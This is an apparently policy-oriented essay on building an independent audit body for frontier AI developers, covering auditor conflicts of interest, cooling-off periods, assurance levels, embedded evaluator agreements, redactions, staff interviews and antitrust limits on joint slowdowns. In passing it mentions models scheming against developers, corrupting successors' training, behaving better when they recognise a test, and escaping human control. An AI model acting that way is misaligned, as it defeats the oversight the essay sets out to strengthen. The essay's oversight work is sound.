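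Recusal can't resolve some conflicts of interest. Matt Clifford, the founding chair of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, took a job at Anthropic while keeping the chair. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that he resigned from the agency on September 7 after an MP raised the conflict. The safeguards against that conflict had lasted five days, according to Stan's *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026). The agency funds research and doesn't audit anyone, so an auditor with a current job at a developer would have an even weaker case for staying.

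### Rotation, contracts and cooling-off periods

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has traditionally moved its resident inspectors to another plant after seven years at most, so that they don't become part of the local team. It also bars many employees, their spouses and their minor children from owning shares in listed nuclear companies.

The IAEA's statute requires it to keep permanent staff to a minimum. It hires most professionals on fixed-term contracts and normally limits their service to about seven years. This brings in people from many countries, but the agency regularly loses experienced inspectors. Governments may also refuse a proposed inspector, and the IAEA's board can consider repeated refusals.

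At the PCAOB, the concern is staff who leave for the firms it inspects. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the board, bars former board members from practising before it for one year and allows a ban of up to a year for former staff. The ban covers only practice before the board, so a former inspector can still take a job at an accounting firm and bring confidential knowledge along. KPMG, for example, hired PCAOB staff and used stolen lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. It paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly for this.

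General federal law has the same gap. Former officials may never represent a private party on a specific matter they handled in government, and senior ones may not lobby their old agency for a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. These rules mostly restrict contact with former colleagues, so they wouldn't stop a CAISSI evaluator from joining a developer the week after leaving.

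The audit body needs to rotate its auditors more often than nuclear regulators rotate their inspectors, because an auditor embedded with an AI developer works beside the same few people every day. Three years with one developer would be long enough to learn its systems. If the body replaced a third of each team every year, the remaining auditors could pass on what they knew to the new ones.

### Whether future jobs make overseers lenient

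The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office, whose examiners often leave for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file patents. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist group, so examiners could not simply pick good ones from a favoured firm.

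Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners who left for a firm had granted it 12.6% to 17.6% more patents. These examiners were also 6.2% to 11% more generous to other firms in the same postcode, which might have hired them too. The effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, a sign of lower quality. The researchers stress that an unspoken understanding could produce this pattern without an explicit deal.

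Other studies point the opposite way. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) cites deHaan and colleagues, who found that aggressive SEC trial lawyers were more likely to get private jobs. It also cites two studies of banking in which lenient regulators struggled to get such jobs. On this view, the prospect of a private job makes overseers stricter, because employers want people with skill and a reputation for toughness. However, these studies mainly show whom employers hired, which is weaker evidence of how the hope of a job affects people still in post.

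The two sets of findings may be compatible. The SEC study measured how tough lawyers were in general, while the patent study compared how the same examiner treated different firms. An ambitious overseer could be strict with most companies and lenient with one. This fits Kempf's finding, cited by Tabakovic and Wollmann, that credit-rating analysts who moved to companies they had rated were slightly generous to those companies but more accurate overall.

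If so, AI auditors are in a worse position than bank examiners, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and every company they audit is a possible employer. The body can still reward strictness by publishing reports under the auditors' names, so that careful work helps their careers. It can also assign staff to developers at random, which would let outsiders check years later, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did, whether auditors had been lenient with the companies that went on to hire them.

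### How long the wait should be

Cooling-off rules can affect officials' behaviour while they are still in their jobs. The one-year federal ban on lobbying a former agency applies only above a certain base salary. Using payroll records covering 22 million federal employees, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found 35 agencies where unusually many people earned just under that limit. In those agencies, an estimated 31% of regulators held their pay down to avoid the ban, giving up about $11,000 a year on average. Evidence from the SEC makes this explanation convincing, because the agency was exempt until 2013 and its staff began to cluster below the limit only afterwards.

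The same agencies also issued fewer and less costly rules, which is consistent with leniency, but they differ from other agencies in too many ways for this to prove the link. In the researchers' model, abolishing the ban would raise recruitment by only 0.1% and leniency by 1.3%. A strict rule could well deter more recruits than the model suggests, because AI specialists have much better outside offers than most officials and a ban on taking a job restricts them more than a ban on lobbying.

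One firm lesson from the salary limit is that the waiting period should depend on what people have seen, never on what they earn. It should apply to an auditor who has read a developer's unredacted records, but not to a payroll accountant. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *the good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025) also argues against one rule for everyone, after finding that the time between leaving an agency and taking a private job varied widely between agencies.

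The right length for a cooling-off period is harder to establish. Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* covers 420,153 people in top posts at 12,869 firms. It finds that firms became more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left government within the previous two years. The results are consistent with firms hiring regulators for their knowledge. Knowledge of frontier models loses its value faster than knowledge of procurement, so one year is a defensible compromise.

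The body should pay departing staff while they wait to join a developer. If 12 specialists left for developers each year and each received $300,000, the cost would be $3.6 million, or about 6% of the budget. The waiting period may also need to be required by law, because California, where several frontier developers are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop people from changing jobs.

### One candidate

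Suppose a candidate, Joan Petrie, left Developer A four months ago after three years of building tests of hacking ability there. She now wants to be a senior evaluator at a body that audits six developers, A to F.

She had a research grant from C that ended six years ago, which needs no action. She is also bound by an agreement not to criticise A, so the body asks A to waive it in writing and would not hire her without the waiver.

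She owns $2 million of vested shares in A and forfeited her unvested shares when she left. A 10% rise in A's value would earn her $200,000, two-thirds of her new salary. A charitable fund she advises holds another $300,000 in A's shares. The company will not arrange a sale for three months. Until she and the fund have sold, she can train colleagues and write tests using public models, but she can't see confidential data from any developer, because bad news about a rival could also raise the value of her shares.

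Her husband works for B and owns shares in it. He agrees to sell them but keeps his job, so she is not allowed to work on B while he is there. The share sale takes three months and her clearance takes five. She stays on public work until the clearance arrives.

An auditor hired from company A is recused from audits of A for two years, and she may never judge the tests she built there. Colleagues auditing A can send her written questions about how the company works, and the body keeps her answers on file. This lets the body use much of the knowledge it hired her for without giving her a say in the verdict.

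Eighteen months later, a recruiter from D calls her. She reports the call that day and, because she is interested in the job, immediately stops working on the audit of D. If she takes the job, she waits a year before starting, and the body pays her during that year.

For most of her time at the body, Petrie can audit four of the six developers, which makes good use of a scarce specialist. The arrangement would fail if too many of her colleagues had the same work history. If 30 of the 84 specialists had recently left A, which may be the largest developer, only 54 could audit it. The body should therefore cap how many people it recruits from any one company.

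## Carrying out an audit

Before they test anything, auditors choose which of a developer's claims to examine, pick a standard to judge them against and agree with the developer on what they may see. Then they collect evidence, hear the developer's response, reach a judgement and publish it. Some months later they return to find out what the developer has changed.

### Choosing the scope

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, for example to hack; model behaviour that the developer did not intend; theft of the model or its users' data; and social harms that AI could cause, such as addiction. A single audit can leave some of these out, as long as other audits cover them. A standing body could plan that coverage over a year, which an auditor hired for one job can't do.

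The audit also has to cover the company. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, thinks such tests miss some of the worst risks. Developers use models internally long before releasing them, and during that time a model with the wrong goals could corrupt the training of its successor. Much also depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model and how staff react to a warning. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to work inside developers, but the Hugging Face break-in supports it.

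Auditors can examine much of the organisation without any new science. To check internal use, they could randomly sample sessions in which staff used an unreleased model and see whether the company's monitors had reviewed them. To test security, they could hire specialists to try to copy a dummy model file out of the company's network. To check safety decisions, they could read the records of the last few occasions when someone wanted to stop a test or delay a release, and see who decided and on what evidence.

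Rival developers have already accepted an examination of this broader kind. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they used internally. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

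### Choosing the standard

Brundage and colleagues would hold a developer to its own safety policies, the law and the industry's best practices. The company's policies are the easiest standard to apply because they already exist and the company can hardly call them unfair. But it can rewrite them, as four leading developers did with their pledges to pause. The audit body should therefore use the versions in force on the day the audit begins and report any later changes.

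Auditors also need a standard for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the minimum conditions evaluators should work under. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, plans to use it to record its working conditions at OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A standing body could go further and refuse to call work an audit if the conditions fell short of the standard.

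### The four AI Assurance Levels

The depth of the audit determines how much confidence anyone should place in the result. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they can judge | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, but largely what the company tells them | Mainly one system | Starting point for frontier AI in general |
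| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Risks across the company | Near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again | The full range of systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible; leading companies should run pilots |
| AAL-4 | Almost nothing on trust | All of the above, with enough confidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible; pilots should come after those for AAL-3 |

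The levels grade the audit, not the developer. A company could get a good verdict at AAL-1 and a terrible one at AAL-2, because auditors at AAL-1 rely mostly on what the company tells them and so find honest mistakes more easily than concealment. The scheme is meant for closed models, and only part of it applies to developers such as Mistral that let anyone download their models.

Higher levels take longer and cost more. Recent projects give a rough idea of the scale, although nobody has officially graded them. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up research there (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*). That is about half a person-year, or $240,000 at AVERI's cost per person. Apollo is sending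 six people to OpenAI for four months, or two person-years, which would cost roughly $0.9 million at the same rate.

Each of those projects covers one subject at one company. The 84 specialists in the earlier example could complete at most 42 projects of Apollo's size in a year, or seven for each of six developers. Training, follow-up visits and emergencies would reduce that number. It would be sensible to spend most of this effort on AAL-2 audits of the leading developers and give the other developers AAL-1 audits.

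### The access agreement

Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators have improved quickly. In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based on a single document, the internal version of the August risk report. Anthropic could veto that review or cut any part of it, though it did neither. METR saw far more for the study of automated research, but Anthropic could still redact anything that wasn't already public.

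The terms Anthropic announced on October 15 are better. Six METR staff now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic has given up its veto and may remove only information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

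OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are narrower:

- Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run.
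- Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

Goodfire's work isn't really an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme as a whole but thought Goodfire's work looked much like contract work.

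The terms differ most in what the assessors may see and publish:

| | METR at Anthropic (October terms) | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert controls in training, testing or internal use | Internal alignment tests |
| Team and time | Six people, with continuing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
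| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on internal-only models |

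OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the scopes were very narrow and that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that nobody had yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors. OpenAI intends to give Transluce broader access for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

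The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying of these terms. The prototype in the Hugging Face break-in was one such model. If Transluce found a serious fault in a prototype like that, it could tell OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full findings, but it could not tell the public.

Transluce has negotiated the right to ask OpenAI for more access during the project, and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Every audit body should negotiate the same terms, so that readers know when a company has refused access.

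All these agreements depend on the developer's continued consent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, pointed out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. A standing body should at least insist on guaranteed access for a fixed period, so that the developer can't cut the audit short over an unwelcome finding in the first month.

### One claim at two depths

Anthropic's claim about automated research shows what auditors can gain from deeper access. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Readers had little way to check this.

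A shallow audit, roughly at AAL-1, would add private documents and the company's answers to questions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in the spring, it saw five passages left out of the public version and a draft of an internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

Even that much access would have exposed a problem with the August claim. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative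 to the public than "less than two".

To find out whether the acceleration was real and what had caused it, METR needed the records behind Anthropic's own figures. It examined test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staff numbers, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica reports that METR confidently ruled out the possibility that the speed-up came just from using more computing power to train models, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

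The deeper work settled a question that the private report alone could not have. It also contributed to METR's view that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

This was still not a full AAL-2 audit, because METR studied one subject and lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Auditors examining the whole company would also have asked who approved the wording of the public report, whether anyone had objected to it, and what Anthropic would have done differently if it had declared the threshold crossed. METR also measured capability with Anthropic's own version of a public index. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic falsified anything, but auditors would need something close to AAL-4 to rule out falsification.

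### From the draft to the follow-up visit

A developer should see the draft of an audit before the public does, because auditors make factual mistakes and may not recognise confidential information. But the developer may use the opportunity to negotiate the verdict. METR dealt with this well after it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic planned changes to the report, so METR wrote an updated review that took them into account. METR (2026) published both reviews together, with an appendix on the differences. A standing body could make it a rule to publish both versions, so that readers could see whether a verdict had been softened.

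The auditors should then reach the judgement themselves, without giving the developer a vote, and disclose how far they agree with one another. Brinsa describes one finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, as the view of most METR staff on the project, so readers can tell that it wasn't unanimous.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that every published audit set out its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company's board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full text, while the public would get a redacted version or a summary.

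Developers also want time before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI issued for assessors in September include time to fix problems first. OpenAI's November agreements also let it request delays. Delay is reasonable for a security hole, but much less so for a finding that managers ignored a warning. The body could allow up to 90 days, a common limit in software security, for flaws that an attacker could exploit, and two weeks for everything else. It would then publish the findings even if the developer had not finished the repairs.

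The original agreement should include the follow-up visit and a date for each recommendation. Otherwise the developer can promise to fix a problem and then refuse to let the auditors back in.

### Trade secrets

A reader who sees only the verdict has to trust the auditors completely.

In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee in Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on automated research. Pip White, who runs Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White (2026) wrote that the missing material was commercially sensitive, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a private copy by December 11.

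Byrne has the better argument in principle, although every additional reader increases the risk of a leak and MPs are not trained to judge the evidence. A standing body could instead have a second team of auditors, who took no part in the first audit, read the unredacted evidence and publicly confirm or dispute the conclusions. Anthropic might find this easier to accept. The secret material would stay in the building, and the public would no longer have to rely on one organisation's word.

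Brundage and colleagues suggest other safeguards for especially sensitive material. The company might show it to only part of the audit team, on company premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might also analyse data that the company won't show to any outsider, and give the auditors a summary. That would work only if the auditors could trust the AI system, which would be harder if the developer built it.

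METR's report also contains a useful table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions should have an expiry date, because much of what Anthropic removed in November 2026 may be harmless by the end of 2027. The body could review each redaction after a year and publish the passage unless the developer showed it was still sensitive.

### Findings that could help an attacker

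Some findings are dangerous to publish. If auditors discover how to make a model help with a biological weapon, for example, revealing the method could do more harm than the audit prevents. Developers already withhold details of such threats for this reason. The auditors can publish that a safeguard failed and how serious the failure was, but give the method only to the developer and the government's testing institute. They should also check that the developer has fixed the weakness, since outsiders won't know how to test for it.

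Thieves may also target the auditors. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

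A standing body could keep most of the evidence on the developers' premises, as OpenAI's assessors will by working on site with OpenAI's devices. This would make the body a less attractive target for thieves, but it may let the developer see what its auditors are searching for. The body should therefore keep its notes and draft findings on its own machines.

### Models that change after the audit

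Anthropic's claim about automated research concerned the models it had on July 15. METR's review of the claim appeared on November 5, almost four months later, and METR's other findings suggest that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. The review was still useful as a check on Anthropic's honesty and judgement, but much less useful for assessing the risk in November.

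Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to every conclusion and withdraw the conclusion automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For the August claim, one condition might be that Anthropic was not using a substantially more capable model internally. The developer would have to report such a change at once, and the auditors would check its records for unreported changes.

The body can repeat some parts of the audit more often than others. A company's decision-making changes slowly, so a thorough examination every year or so is enough. A new model or a serious incident should trigger a special review. Software can monitor things that change daily, such as a safeguard's settings or a model's responses through its public interface, and alert an auditor when they change.

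### Immature tests

The most basic objection is that auditors don't yet know how to measure what matters. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that enthusiasm for "verifying" and "auditing" has run ahead of the science. According to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training has taught the model to do well on such tests.

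METR's work at Anthropic had similar problems, even though progress is easier to measure than a model's intentions. Its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier research.

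An audit body can't wait until these problems are solved, because developers are already making decisions about dangerous models. To avoid overstating what it knows, it should publish ranges, as METR did, and separate questions with a definite answer from matters of judgement. Auditors can establish with some confidence whether a monitor was running, who could have stopped a test or how much computing power a company used. Whether a model would betray its developer in a situation nobody has tested is a matter of judgement, and auditors should make that clear in the published verdict.

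Cotra also wants companies to publish much more of the evidence about risk, because a field can't develop standards from private opinions. Outside researchers, for example, could not properly check or improve METR's analysis of Anthropic because they couldn't see most of the data. Publishing more conflicts with the case for trade secrets, but redactions that expire would help, since even year-old evidence is good enough for improving a method.

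### Staff who are afraid to talk

Auditors can rarely tell from documents which worries people decided not to write down. Von Arx told NPR that interviews with employees help assessors find their blind spots. Employees will speak openly only if they think it is safe.

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain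 such limits an essential part of the deal.

The confirmation rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings. But it may also require Apollo to tell the company what it has heard, and if only a few employees have permission to talk, managers could probably guess who said it.

A dispute at OpenAI has made this fear more concrete. On October 9 the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

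The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, treated the case as evidence against self-regulation in the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

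Outsiders can't tell from these statements which side is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, but an employee can honestly believe that a disclosure was part of the job. Whichever account is true, the case could frighten other employees, because they may not know what they can safely tell an auditor.

A standing body should settle what employees may share with its auditors before the first interview. Its agreement with the developer could state that employees may show the auditors anything within the scope of the audit, and that doing so never counts as a breach of confidentiality. The auditors would be bound to secrecy themselves and would choose whom to interview. They would talk to many people in each team, including some picked at random, so that an interview didn't mark anyone out as a critic.

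The developer would also have to notify the body before dismissing anyone on the relevant teams, so that the interviews stayed confidential. If the auditors had interviewed the person in the past year, the body would have the developer show its reasons to an independent reviewer. The agreement should also copy the nuclear rule against warning staff that inspectors have arrived.

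## Acting on the findings

An audit makes a developer safer only if a bad finding has consequences. These range from private advice, which needs no legal power, to a slowdown across the industry, which American antitrust law may forbid.

### Seven consequences, from weakest to strongest

| Consequence | Legal power it needs | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | None, once the developer lets the auditors in | Thank the auditors and do nothing |
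| Confidential grade | An agreement on who sees the grade | Leave the body, or keep the grade from its own directors |
| Public report | A right to publish, in a contract or a law | Delay or redact the report, or weaken the promise it had broken |
| Loss of certification | None to withdraw a private certificate, but a law, insurers or customers must give it value | Find a more lenient certifier, or sell to customers who don't ask |
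| Referral to a regulator | Permission to share confidential evidence, and a law that the regulator can enforce | Argue that it broke no law, or lobby the regulator's superiors |
| Blocked release | A statute | Use the model internally, or release it as a minor update |
| Coordinated slowdown | A statute or an antitrust exemption | Carry on in secret |

Advice is the easiest of the body's responses to ignore, but the body can ask the developer's directors to answer it in writing by a fixed date, so they can't later claim they didn't know about it. A grade works better if the body also sends it to insurers, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does with its confidential ratings.

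A developer can weaken a public report in advance by changing its own rules. The law firm Cravath (2026) reported in February that Anthropic would no longer commit to unilaterally delaying potentially dangerous research if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An auditor who applies the new policy can't fault Anthropic for continuing such research in that situation.

A certificate is useful only if customers insist on it. The federal government could be one such customer under OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, published in June, which would bar agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. If several bodies issue certificates, they should tell one another which developers they have refused.

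How much a referral achieves depends on the law behind it. The Institute for Security and Technology calls audits and disclosure the "detection layer" of OpenAI's blueprint and finds the "consequence layer" much less developed. The blueprint would preserve liability for severe harms, but it doesn't set a standard of care or specify who could sue. Anthropic's rival framework is more definite about consequences. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, it would let governments block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe and impose fines tied to worldwide revenue that rise with each violation.

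The US government has already restricted models without a law written for that purpose. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party on June 10. Two days later, an export-control directive restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted it on June 30. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. A blocking power needs published criteria, because without them a developer can't prepare for a test or argue that it passed. The power should also cover developers' internal use of their models.

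### When to keep a finding confidential

People admit mistakes more readily when reports are confidential, but companies are more likely to correct them under public pressure. Suppose a public finding would cost a developer $50 million in lost business, and auditors would discover a hidden problem one time in five. Hiding the problem would then cost the developer an expected $10 million, much less than reporting it. The body can encourage reporting by making a developer caught hiding a problem lose more than five times what an honest report would cost, or by keeping some self-reported problems confidential.

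Confidentiality suits near misses, unconfirmed suspicions and mistakes by individual employees. It matters most in a voluntary body, which sees only what developers choose to show it. A finding should be public if customers or bystanders bear the risk and could protect themselves, if the developer has publicly claimed the opposite, or if managers hid the problem.

INPO can work with more secrecy than an AI body could because other utilities and a shared insurer privately put pressure on weak plants. An AI developer's rivals might be pleased to see it fail. Publishing lessons with the company's name removed won't help much, since readers could often guess which of six developers was involved. Protecting the employee who spoke up and naming the company is more useful.

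The two approaches also work in sequence. A self-reported problem could stay confidential while the developer fixes it, then become public automatically if the developer misses the agreed deadline. The board would not have to vote on publication, so a developer would gain little by lobbying its members.

### An evaluator that can't block a release

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the government's testing institute, then called CAISI, would evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend fixes but not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

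The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that "mandatory" here becomes closer to "advisory". It considers disclosure and later liability workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, which a lawsuit can't undo. The deadline adds to the problem because the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. A developer could exploit this by submitting several models at once or answering questions slowly.

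The argument for OpenAI's design is serious. A veto lets a single government office keep a company's product from the public, and the institute accepts that avoiding this is a legitimate aim. An agency without a deadline could also block a product by doing nothing.

The institute suggests giving CAISI a time-limited extension when it is late, instead of granting the developer automatic permission. One extension of two weeks would be reasonable if CAISI has to publish what it still needs to test. The review period should start only when the developer has handed over everything the evaluators need. More money would also help, and a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget. However, the institute expects shortages of experts and classified computing facilities to remain the main limits.

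The blueprint's ban on government use might partly make up for the weak deadline. A model released after a missed deadline would still lack an evaluation, so federal agencies presumably couldn't use it. The ban would matter to a developer with large government contracts, but it wouldn't protect anyone outside those agencies.

### Why developers may not be allowed to slow down together

A developer may stop work on its own. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that an agreement between competitors to pause is legally much riskier.

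Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are usually illegal per se, and a joint pause looks a lot like such an agreement.

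Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a safety test. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly they commit themselves:

- If each developer decides for itself, the risk is low, but rivals may not stop.
- If they sign a formal agreement, a court could find it illegal per se.
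- If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

A standing audit body would be that shared auditor, so its independence wouldn't necessarily make the arrangement lawful. The promises and checks that make a pause credible would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

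Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause meant to prevent a catastrophe. A company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation and triple damages.

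On September 18 four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built almost entirely from public statements. Amodei had published an essay that urged a coordinated slowdown and said some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance.

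The plaintiffs say the deal reduces the value of paid AI subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) noted. They think developers who want everyone to slow down must ask the government rather than arrange it among themselves.

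### Three ways to make a slowdown lawful

**Guidance.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could explain which agreements they would accept. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance to an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But Just Security notes that the agencies often take months to issue individual opinions, which is too slow for an urgent finding. Guidance also doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

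Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have drafted an antitrust exemption in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies agree to delay training or releasing AI if their only purpose was to reduce certain serious security risks, including loss of human control. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand, describing the risk and the restriction. If sued, they would have to prove their good faith and purpose. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the risks overall.

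The bill has some gaps. Companies would have to give notice but wouldn't need approval, and the notice would stay secret. The bill sets no time limit on an agreement. The clause stating that the bill does not permit price-fixing or dividing up markets covers information sharing but not agreed delays. The "exclusive purpose" test should catch most abuses, but only after someone investigates. An audit body could strengthen the bill by certifying the danger described in the notice, and Congress could make each agreement expire after, say, 90 days unless the auditors confirmed that the danger remained.

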